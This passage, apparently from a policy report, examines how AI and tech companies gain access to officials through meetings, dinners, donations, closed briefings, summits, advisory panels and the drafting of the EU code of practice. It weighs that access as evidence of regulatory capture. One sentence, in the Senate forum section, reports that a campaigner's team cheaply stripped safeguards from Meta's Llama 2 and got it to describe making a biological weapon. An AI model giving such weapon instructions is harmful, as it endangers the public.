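Even if access did raise share prices, it may not have done so by changing regulation. A White House meeting can also bring a company a government contract, help with a foreign government, early knowledge of a policy, or a photograph that impresses customers. Brown and Huang found that companies won more federal contracts after meetings, but in a brief for the Cato Institute they estimated that the extra profit from those contracts explained only about 11% of the rise in share prices. Regulation might account for much of the rest, but its share cannot be determined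 from the study.

Their direct evidence on regulation is the least precise part of the paper. They found that companies were more likely to get "regulatory relief" after meetings, but they measured relief by the tone of news about regulation. Good news would count towards capture only if the regulator had dropped a justified case, and it may instead mean that the regulator dropped an unjustified one or that the company got good publicity.

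In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Brown and Huang cite a 2015 Wall Street Journal article that linked Google's frequent White House visits to the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust investigation of the company. Both the visits and the decision happened, but the link between them is an inference. A study of 2,286 visits can show that visits and favorable decisions coincide more often than they would by chance, but it cannot identify which cases involved a bargain.

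The sample also ends before today's leading frontier AI companies had much reason to meet with a president. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and neither had publicly traded shares whose price such a study could track. Researchers also could not repeat the study for Trump's first term, because his administration closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017, citing national security and privacy.

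## Dinners, gifts and paid travel

An executive's meeting in a minister's office usually has an appointment, a set subject and a civil servant taking notes, while a dinner may have none of these and can last all evening. Companies also give officials gifts and pay for their travel. In AI, the official is often the host, as when a president invites executives to dinner. Few of these occasions involve an explicit bargain, but they may still change decisions.

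### How hospitality can work without a bargain

One reason is reciprocity, the feeling that people should return favours. The psychologist Dennis Regan tested it in *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971). An accomplice bought some participants a soft drink, and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets from him. Those who had received a drink bought nearly twice as many tickets, and how much they liked him made little difference.

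Liking someone can still matter over a longer period. An official who has got to know a chief executive may find it harder to believe that the company hid a bad test result. Repeated contact also means the official knows whom to ring with a technical question, so hears that company's answer first.

Time with an official is valuable to a company even if nobody ends up grateful or friendly. Officials have few free evenings, and an evening spent with one company is unavailable to a university researcher or a rival. A cap on the price of the meal may weaken reciprocity, but the company still gets the official's time, even if they split the bill.

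### What drug-company meals show

Nobody has measured how dinners affect officials who regulate AI. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can match drug companies' payments to doctors with what those doctors prescribe. US drug companies have had to report these payments since 2013, and Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, publishes what each doctor prescribes.

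DeJong and colleagues (2016) did this in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*. They chose four heavily promoted brand-name drugs and compared doctors who had received a meal linked to the drug with doctors who had not, in a sample of about 280,000. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average. For doctors who had received a single meal, the odds of prescribing the promoted drug instead of its alternatives were higher by these factors:

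| Promoted drug | Used for | Odds, compared with doctors who had no meal |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Cholesterol | 1.18 times |
| Olmesartan | Blood pressure | 1.52 times |
| Nebivolol | Blood pressure | 1.70 times |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 2.18 times |

The absolute difference for desvenlafaxine is small, because the drug made up only about 0.6% of prescriptions of its type, and odds 2.18 times as high would put its share at about 1.3%. More meals and more expensive meals were both associated with more prescribing.

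Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covers 667,278 doctors, and those who had received any industry payment were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. The link was stronger when the payment came from the drug's maker. In *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia*, doctors who took gifts worth less than $500 a year prescribed drugs averaging $114 per claim, compared with $85 for doctors who took none.

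These are all correlations, and drug companies do not choose their dinner guests at random. Sales representatives have good reason to feed doctors who already prescribe the product or seem about to. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows the size of this problem most clearly. The researchers matched 102,590 doctors on their characteristics and found that those who had received insulin-related payments in 2016 had 57.8 more insulin claims each in 2017. But when they compared how much each doctor's claims had changed since 2016, the gap was only 2.4.

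So about 4% of the gap opened during that year, and the rest already existed. Earlier meals may have caused some of the older gap, in which case 2.4 understates the effect of years of payments. But 2.4 would overstate the effect if companies picked doctors whose insulin prescribing was already growing.

Following doctors over time gives slightly better evidence that visits influence prescribing. The 2017 review *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* includes a study that tracked family doctors as sales representatives visited them. The odds of favouring the promoted drug were 2.39 times as high after the first visit and rose again after the second, but not clearly after the third. However, the researchers warned that representatives may have chosen practices that were likely to adopt the drug anyway.

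The results for hospitality are mixed. Another review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, describes a company that paid all the expenses of doctors attending its symposium. The doctors then prescribed two of its drugs at three times their earlier rate, though they insisted that the trip had not affected them. The same review found no significant link between industry-paid lunches or dinners and doctors' requests to add the company's drug to a hospital's approved list. A meal probably shifts prescribing on average, but by much less than the raw comparisons suggest.

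### How far the finding carries over to officials

A small bias should affect any one decision by an official less than it would a doctor's. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs decides alone, many times a week, and pays nothing for the choice. When an official drafts a testing requirement for frontier models, lawyers, economists and ministers read the draft, and the official usually has to give reasons. But officials make far fewer decisions, and each affects a whole industry, so a bias that does influence one could matter more.

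The medical studies also cannot separate the effect of the food from that of the sales pitch that came with it, and the same would be true of a dinner with an AI company. Nobody could use the studies' figures to predict how an official will behave.

Two lessons do seem to carry over. First, an official's sincere belief that a dinner made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't, since the doctors at the symposium believed the same. Second, cheap hospitality is not obviously harmless. The average meal in DeJong and colleagues' data cost little enough that a US federal employee could have accepted it.

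### What officials may accept

Gift rules differ a good deal between governments.

| Officials | Gifts | Meals and other hospitality |
|---|---|---|
| US executive branch staff | Up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source, never cash | Same limits, unless an exception applies |
| US president and vice president | No dollar limit | No dollar limit |
| Members of the US Congress | Under $50 each and under $100 a year from one source, but not from lobbyists or companies that employ them | Same limits, with an exception for large events |
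| UK ministers | Nothing that might appear to compromise their judgement; they may keep acceptable gifts worth up to £140 | Same test, with no fixed sum |
| UK civil servants | Nothing that people might reasonably see as compromising their judgement or integrity | Same test; departments add their own rules |
| European commissioners | Up to €150 | Only where diplomatic custom or courtesy calls for it |
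| European Commission staff | Up to €50 without asking, €50 to €150 with permission, nothing above that | With permission, which the guidelines presume for simple working meals |

The US limits apply to gifts from anyone whose business the employee's agency affects, and to gifts given because of the employee's job. An employee cannot pay $10 towards a $30 dinner to bring it within the limit. The Standards of Ethical Conduct, which contain these limits, make an exception for widely attended gatherings. An employee may go to a large event and eat there for free if people with a range of views will attend and the agency decides in writing that its interest in sending someone outweighs the appearance of influence. The exception does not cover travel, but a separate law lets agencies accept payment from outside organisations for travel to meetings.

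This exception is sensible, since officials should be able to attend industry conferences. But it also allows a reception for 200 people, where a company may get half an hour with the official it came to see. A $25 lunch with one researcher is still not allowed, even though it may influence nobody.

The British test is broader, because it covers a cheap dinner at a sensitive time as well as an expensive one. But it depends on what the minister or civil servant thinks would look improper, and someone who wants to accept an invitation is not the best judge of that. The European Commission had a similar problem with paid travel. In 2023 Politico reported that Henrik Hololei, who ran the Commission's transport department, had taken free flights on Qatar Airways while his department was negotiating an aviation agreement with Qatar. Hololei had cleared himself of any conflict of interest, as the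 rules then allowed. The Commission later tightened its rules on travel that outsiders pay for.

### What the limits leave out

Much of what an AI company can offer an official has no market price, so price limits on gifts do not apply to it. Examples include a speaking slot at a well-known conference, a seat next to a famous founder, an introduction to investors, or a photograph that makes a minister look modern. Politicians who want to be associated with technology may value this kind of status far more than a free meal. In the United States, free attendance at an event on the day an official speaks there for their agency does not count as a gift.

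Gift rules also cover only what officials receive, so they do not apply to dinners that the government hosts. The best-known dinner in AI policy was of this kind. On 4 September 2025, Trump hosted about two dozen technology leaders in the White House State Dining Room, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

Television cameras recorded the opening of the dinner, when the guests took turns praising the president and several told him how much they planned to invest. Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump that he had not been sure which number the president wanted. Trump also congratulated Pichai on a judge's decision two days earlier not to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Trump's Justice Department had asked for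 that sale and still had to decide whether to appeal.

That evening is better evidence of what each side wanted from the other than of influence on policy, because nothing public links it to a particular decision. The president wanted investment figures and praise on camera, and the executives wanted his goodwill, in some cases while his government was suing them. There is no public record of what they said after the cameras left.

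British examples are smaller and come from the government's own records. In the first quarter of 2024, DSIT officials had dinner with Scale AI, a US company that prepares training data for AI developers, and with the London investment firm Deep Science Ventures. They also had lunch with IBM, according to UKTN's *IBM, Scale AI, Deep Science Ventures*. In the same months they held ordinary meetings with Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Lunch with a computing company is unremarkable, and UKTN reported no decision that followed from these meals.

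UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* reported that a DSIT official flew to a Google dinner and "strategic dialogue" in October 2024, at a cost to the taxpayer of more than £6,000. Google did not pay for the flight, so the official owed it nothing for that, but the company still got the official's time. Google also had at least eight meetings with senior DSIT officials that quarter, more than any other company.

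### Nvidia, the dinner and the ballroom

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier AI models, and since 2022 the US government has restricted which chips the company can sell to China. On 4 April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where a place reportedly cost $1 million. Officials had been planning for months to restrict the H20, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could then legally sell in China. According to two unnamed sources cited in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner.

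Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had attended the dinner, but denied paying $1 million, according to *Sex-Mad CEO Cornered Over Mar-a-Lago Dinner With Trump* (Tomazin, 2026). Tomazin also repeats an earlier Daily Beast report that Huang began arguing against the H20 restrictions at the dinner. Feng and Allyn, writing soon after the dinner, said it was unclear whether he had spoken to Trump at all.

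There were other possible reasons for a pause. One of Feng and Allyn's sources said that it came after Nvidia promised new investment in US data centres. The export control office was also short of staff, and its most senior expert had left. Any help the dinner gave Nvidia lasted only five days, because the company disclosed in a securities filing that on 9 April, the day Feng and Allyn's report came out, the government had told it that H20 exports to China would need a licence. The government reversed itself again in July, soon after Huang met Trump at the White House, but by then Huang had had many other chances to make his case.

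Nvidia then made a much larger gift, $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), drawing on Huang's sworn interview with two House committees, reported that someone contacted the company in October 2025 to ask for money. Huang said that the caller was from the White House and described what other donors had given, but NBC News, citing one unnamed source, identified the caller as a Trump fundraiser who works outside government. Nvidia's board chose the top donation tier, and the company asked for anonymity. The money went through a non-profit, the Trust for the National Mall. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said that Trump had asked for the gift himself, but the interview transcript does not support this.

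At the time, Nvidia wanted permission to sell more advanced chips in China. On 31 October, Huang told reporters that the decision was Trump's. On 8 December, Trump approved sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, in return for 25% of the revenue. Huang testified that there was "no relationship" between the gift and the decision.

The timing is consistent with an exchange, but also with other explanations. Trump agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in the weeks between the gift and the approval. He also opened the bargaining by asking for 50% of the revenue, which would be unusual if he were returning a favour. Nvidia was not the only large donor, as Apple also gave $25 million, according to the donor list described in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House named Google, Meta, Microsoft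 and Amazon among the donors in 2025.

A company may also give to avoid disfavour rather than to win anything. Huang said it "didn't occur to me" to call the request inappropriate, and a company with a $50 billion market at stake might understandably not look for reasons to refuse. That makes the request more troubling than the gift. An office with a decision pending on a company should not ask that company for money, whatever the office then decides.

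### The Nvidia affair of November 2026

In November 2026 news broke that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that US officials suspected of diverting them to China. Some officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, while others say the evidence does not prove it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November and was back as chief executive by the start of December. The affair is mostly about smuggling and espionage, but it also involves personal access to officials.

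Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, runs the department that controls chip exports and houses CAISI. *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia's CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (Moore, 2026) quotes him calling Huang a "national treasure" on a podcast in January and recalling that he had promised Huang "really easy access" to Trump. In July he met Huang while his department was investigating possible breaches of the export rules on Nvidia's chips.

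Six unnamed sources cited by Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, said that Trump approved action against the suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled it each time. Lutnick's department denied that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confronted him, and would not immediately comment on the rest. Some on-the-record statements support the account. Bessent said on television that several departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the list of companies that need a licence to receive advanced chips, and that Commerce "has the pen". Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

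The evidence of delay is fairly good, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. Lutnick told colleagues that the curbs would start a trade war with China, a concern he could have had without ever meeting Huang. Huang had also spent over a year arguing to him and Trump that selling weaker chips to China kept it dependent on American ones. If that argument convinced Lutnick, the delay looks more like information or cultural capture than a favour to a friend. Money is another possible cause. Cantor Fitzgerald, which Lutnick used to run and his sons now run, held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Cantor says its holdings came from clients' transactions.

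At least one approach by Nvidia failed. According to an unnamed official whose account Public Trust Tracker summarises, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the officials investigating Megaspeed in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given permission to contact them. The investigators declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". No payment to an official is on record, and prosecutors have announced no charges.

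Nvidia was not the only company with access. Before deciding, Trump phoned Elon Musk, whose company competes in frontier AI, on 5 November, and Musk supported the curbs. Politicians also sought out Nvidia during Huang's absence. Huang testified that Trump called him twice and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick is due to testify to the same committee on 17 December.

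## Closed briefings, summits and invited consultations

Officials also meet AI companies in groups, at briefings, summits and consultations. These meetings often take place before officials have drafted anything, so attendees can influence which ideas go into the draft, as Hassabis could when he met Kyle in 2024.

### How a gathering shapes a policy

The host first chooses whom to invite. If a ministry asks ten people for advice on testing frontier models and eight of them work for developers, most of the discussion will be about what is practical for developers, even if all ten are honest. People who weren't invited can send a letter, but they have to guess which arguments to answer. The host often has ordinary reasons for inviting mostly developers, since they have the models and space is limited.

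The host also sets the agenda, sometimes after asking the guests what they would like to discuss. A session on cyber attacks tends to produce plans for tests of cyber attacks. Other risks, such as biased hiring software, may not come up, even though nobody argued for leaving them out. Agenda-setting is therefore hard to document, but most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought it was important.

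Once somebody writes a first draft, later commenters have to argue for each change separately, so a passage that nobody has time to challenge usually survives. A company that already has its own safety policy is well placed to influence the draft, because busy officials can borrow the policy's structure. That may be sensible, since the policy may be the best draft anyone has.

To trace a change in a text to a meeting's attendees, a researcher needs to know who they were, what they asked for, and what the text said before and after the meeting. Few meetings leave a record of all this, and almost none of it is on record for the US framework for reviewing frontier models.

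### The framework of August 2026

The order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to design its voluntary review scheme. On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but would not say what the scheme contained or who had seen it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already given the administration feedback on a draft.

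Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies commented on an early draft that officials then rewrote. If so, the developers most likely to be reviewed had a say in the rules while almost everyone else was still waiting to learn what they were.

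On Tuesday 4 August, company staff went to the White House to go through the framework with the Office of the National Cyber Director. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that more than ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework came up. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that some smaller companies also attended.

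Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

### What leaked

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who described the framework to Caputo and Curi:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two.
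- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are excluded, and a clause rules out reading the framework as a restriction on them after release.
- The government reviews a model during a 30-day period before release, keeping it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration do the review, instead of a single agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This saves reviewers from testing a model that will change, but faults found this late cost more to fix, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

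Caputo and Curi wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but this leaked detail does not specify whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, so the limit would apply to how companies use unreleased models. It could also mean government employees, since the June order called for rules on insider risk while the government has access. The public cannot tell which reading is right without the text.

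The most important detail is the exclusion of open models, which *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported separately. Its obvious supporters are Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had campaigned together against early restrictions on open models and all attended on 4 August. But officially the agencies had finished the framework by 1 August, so the exclusion should already have been in it. The three companies that reportedly commented on the draft mostly sell closed models, and are unlikely to have asked for an exemption that helped their open rivals.

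The administration also had its own reasons for the exclusion. It had promoted American open models since 2025, and it could not expect Chinese developers to volunteer theirs for review. Excluding open models is still odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall one once people have downloaded it, so a check before release is more valuable. The exclusion also covers the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, as Nolan notes, most worry Washington.

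None of this shows that a company caused the exclusion. It is unclear whether the exclusion even favours open developers. They avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### Who was left out, and the case for secrecy

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally kept smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. A developer that has not seen the framework cannot easily decide whether to volunteer, and may not know whether its next model would qualify. Members of Congress were drafting AI laws without access to the framework, and allied governments did not know whether they could be among the "trusted partners" who get early access.

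There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the scheme secret. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage. If those were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. The order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

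That is a refusal to publish with no reason given. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who may take part, how long a review lasts, who conducts it, and what the government may do with a model. Those demanding publication mostly accept this division. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework, while acknowledging that he might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

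The groups that signed included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which generally want more regulation, and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally want less. They warned that showing a framework only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models.

Supporters of regulation worry most that nobody can check whether the reviews are any good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

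Opponents worry that the government is acquiring a power it was never granted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would burden companies more than the Biden administration's rules had. Both complaints could be true, since a secret review could be too weak to catch a dangerous model and still let officials punish a company they dislike.

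### Whether companies could refuse

These companies had reason to fear the regulators they met in private, even if the meetings also looked like an opportunity. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps made the scheme voluntary in name only.

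Conner grants that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument also depends on a fairly natural inference about how OpenAI understood what had happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom 高 quotes, likewise thought companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

If they are right, the briefing is a poor example of capture, because companies that accept terms out of fear of the alternative are not getting the policy they wanted. They may still gain an advantage over rivals who never saw the terms, so the same meeting could involve both government pressure and a benefit to the companies invited. Without the draft, the companies' comments and the final text, outsiders cannot tell how much of each there was, or trace any line of the framework to a person in the room.

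### Where the framework stood in December 2026

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over government power, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants, terms for taking part and legal authority, according to its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026). It asked them to hurry because companies were already submitting new models for review. It sued in early September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reported that it also wants a court order to stop the agencies withholding records that are not classified.

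The framework was unpublished when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. By early December, the White House had still not announced its release.

Meanwhile, the White House made a second agreement with developers and published it. On 29 September, Trump hosted the major US AI companies and released the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Its four commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a self-regulatory framework.

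On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the pledges, which the companies and an administration task force had agreed at a meeting. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

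The accord does not replace the framework, and it came from the same kind of invited meeting. But anyone can read it and check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, though nobody can check who proposed the audits or whether the companies negotiated to remove stronger measures.

### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Other governments and legislatures have used formats that leave more evidence.

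| Format | Who took part | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2026 | Selected companies | Leaks |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | More than 150 invited experts over nine sessions | Guest lists, written statements and a final roadmap |
| International AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Governments, with invited companies, researchers and civil society groups | Declarations, company pledges and some sessions |
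| EU code of practice, 2024 to 2025 | Nearly 1,000 participants | Three drafts and the final code |

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with three other senators, two of them Republicans. He said ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. The first forum had 22 guests, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Reporters could not attend, and senators had to submit their questions in writing.

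Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress in private with no questions asked. Schumer thought people would speak more frankly without cameras, and some evidence suggests they did. Tristan Harris, who runs the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, reportedly told the room that his team had cheaply removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model and got it to describe how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that the information was already online. Senators heard both the claim and the reply, which would not have happened if Zuckerberg had lobbied them by phone.

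In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap, which most prominently recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The figure came from a public report that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issued in 2021, two years before the first forum. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired that commission and was also a guest at the forum.

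There is less to trace on regulation, because the roadmap contained no bill and mostly asked Senate committees to consider laws. Civil society groups published a rival report criticising it for favouring industry. They had attended some of the forums, and their statements are on the record, so readers can see which of their proposals the senators did not take up. The forums did not lead Congress to pass a broad AI law, so they are fairly good evidence that well-attended meetings can produce very little, but only weak evidence of capture.

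### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned risks including "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the first global AI summit, and the government then limited its subject to frontier AI, mainly misuse and loss of control. The summit took place at Bletchley Park that November.

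The order of events suggests that the companies helped set the agenda, but prominent scientists with no company to protect, such as Geoffrey Hinton, were giving the same warnings that month. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including British trade unions, signed an open letter complaining that the summit shut out the people AI was already affecting and neglected harms such as unfair dismissal by algorithm.

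The Bletchley summit produced a declaration by 28 countries and the EU. Diplomats had agreed the wording beforehand and the British government published it on the first day, so the debates at the summit cannot have shaped it. The diplomats have not published their drafts.

Company influence is most visible at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had published a policy of this type in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit, so the commitments spread a format that leading developers already used. The facts are consistent with industry writing its own rules, and also with governments getting ten or more other companies to match the most careful ones. The pledge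 was stricter than what most signatories had done before.

Later hosts chose other subjects. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France emphasised investment and public-interest AI, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, which the British government said had too little on global governance and national security. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on AI's benefits and access for developing countries, and more than 80 countries endorsed its declaration.

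The risks named at the summits changed greatly in just over two years, while many of the same executives kept attending. The changes of host and US president explain more of that shift than who attended, though companies also had access to the governments involved between summits.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The EU AI Office began drafting the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and national governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text in four working groups. They released drafts in November, December and March, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than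 two months late.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access. They said that other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they could submit written questions and vote for one another's. The Commission could answer that providers must carry out the code. It also needed them to sign it, and because they could refuse, they would have had leverage that critics lacked even without separate workshops.

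Because the drafts are public, readers can compare them, and some changes did favour providers.

- **Discrimination.** In the third draft, large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks they might consider. The final code requires providers to think about risks to fundamental rights when they identify risks, but names only four that all must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.
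- **Copyright.** The third draft asked signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data that they got from others had been collected by crawlers that obeyed website owners' instructions. The final code has no such measure.
- **External testing.** Google publicly objected in February 2025 to compulsory testing by outsiders. The final code keeps it for the most capable models, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

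The first change has a good explanation other than the providers' influence. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate, so the chairs may simply have been following the law. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act disagreed, and protested that the change made protection of fundamental rights optional. The copyright change is harder to explain without the providers' influence, since rights holders had wanted the text to go further. But the drafts show only that the text moved towards the providers' position, not whether a workshop, a written comment or a worry about legal certainty caused the change.

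Providers' decisions on signing also show how far they succeeded in shaping the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was among the providers with access to the drafting, but it refused to sign, saying that the code went well beyond the Act.

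## Advisory bodies and part-time government advisers

Governments appoint outsiders to councils and expert groups, and sometimes as part-time officials. These advisers may stay for years, whereas a consultation usually ends when officials finish the text. The public usually learns who the advisers are, because governments like to announce them, but often learns much less about what they advised.

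### What a seat gives its holder

Suppose a department invites the chief executive of an AI company to join a panel on AI in electricity grids. The panel's papers show the executive what the department is planning, perhaps months before other companies find out. When the panel draws up options, the executive can propose some and criticise others, so the minister may never see an option that the company dislikes. The company can tell customers and legislators that the government values its judgement. The executive also gets to know the officials who run the panel and can call them later about other matters.

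The government also benefits, because it gets advice for little or no pay. Members of a mixed panel can also correct each other, whereas nobody could correct David Sacks when he phoned the president in May 2026.

A seat on an advisory panel may also add very little to a member's influence. Officials can ignore the panel's advice, and governments tend to appoint people who already have access to them. Trump had hosted Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg before he named them to his science council in 2026, so it is hard to say what either gained from the appointment.

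### Representatives and independent experts

Some members of an advisory panel speak for a company or another group, while others give their own judgement. US rules treat the two very differently, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). A representative, such as a trade union official or a company's policy chief, is not a government employee. Representatives are expected to be biased, so agencies do not review their finances for conflicts of interest. An independent expert from outside government normally becomes a special government employee, a temporary official who must disclose financial interests to the agency and follow the conflict-of-interest laws.

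Exempting representatives from conflict-of-interest review is sensible as long as they are labeled correctly. If Google's representative objects to a rule that would cost Google money, the other members can take that interest into account. They can't do the same for a professor who consults for Google unless they know about the consulting. But when the law that set up a panel doesn't specify how to classify its members, the agency decides, and it can avoid a conflict review by calling an expert a representative. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2004 that some agencies had done this.

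### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, when federal committees had multiplied and a Senate report warned that without scrutiny they might exert "subjective influence not in the public interest". The Act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up a group to get its advice, or controls a group that somebody else set up, and at least one member is not a permanent federal employee. In the 2023 financial year, agencies reported 1,021 such committees. These committees can only advise, and they have several duties:

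- **Charter.** The committee cannot meet until the government has filed a charter setting out its purpose and duties.
- **Balance.** Its members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".
- **Open meetings.** The government must announce meetings in the Federal Register and let the public attend, and anyone may send in a written statement.
- **Minutes.** These must record who attended and what they discussed, even if the meeting was closed.
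- **Supervision.** A federal officer must attend every meeting.

If a committee advises the president, the government must tell Congress what it did with the committee's public recommendations. A committee can close a meeting for any of ten reasons. One is to protect trade secrets, which could include a lot of what AI developers might tell a panel about their models.

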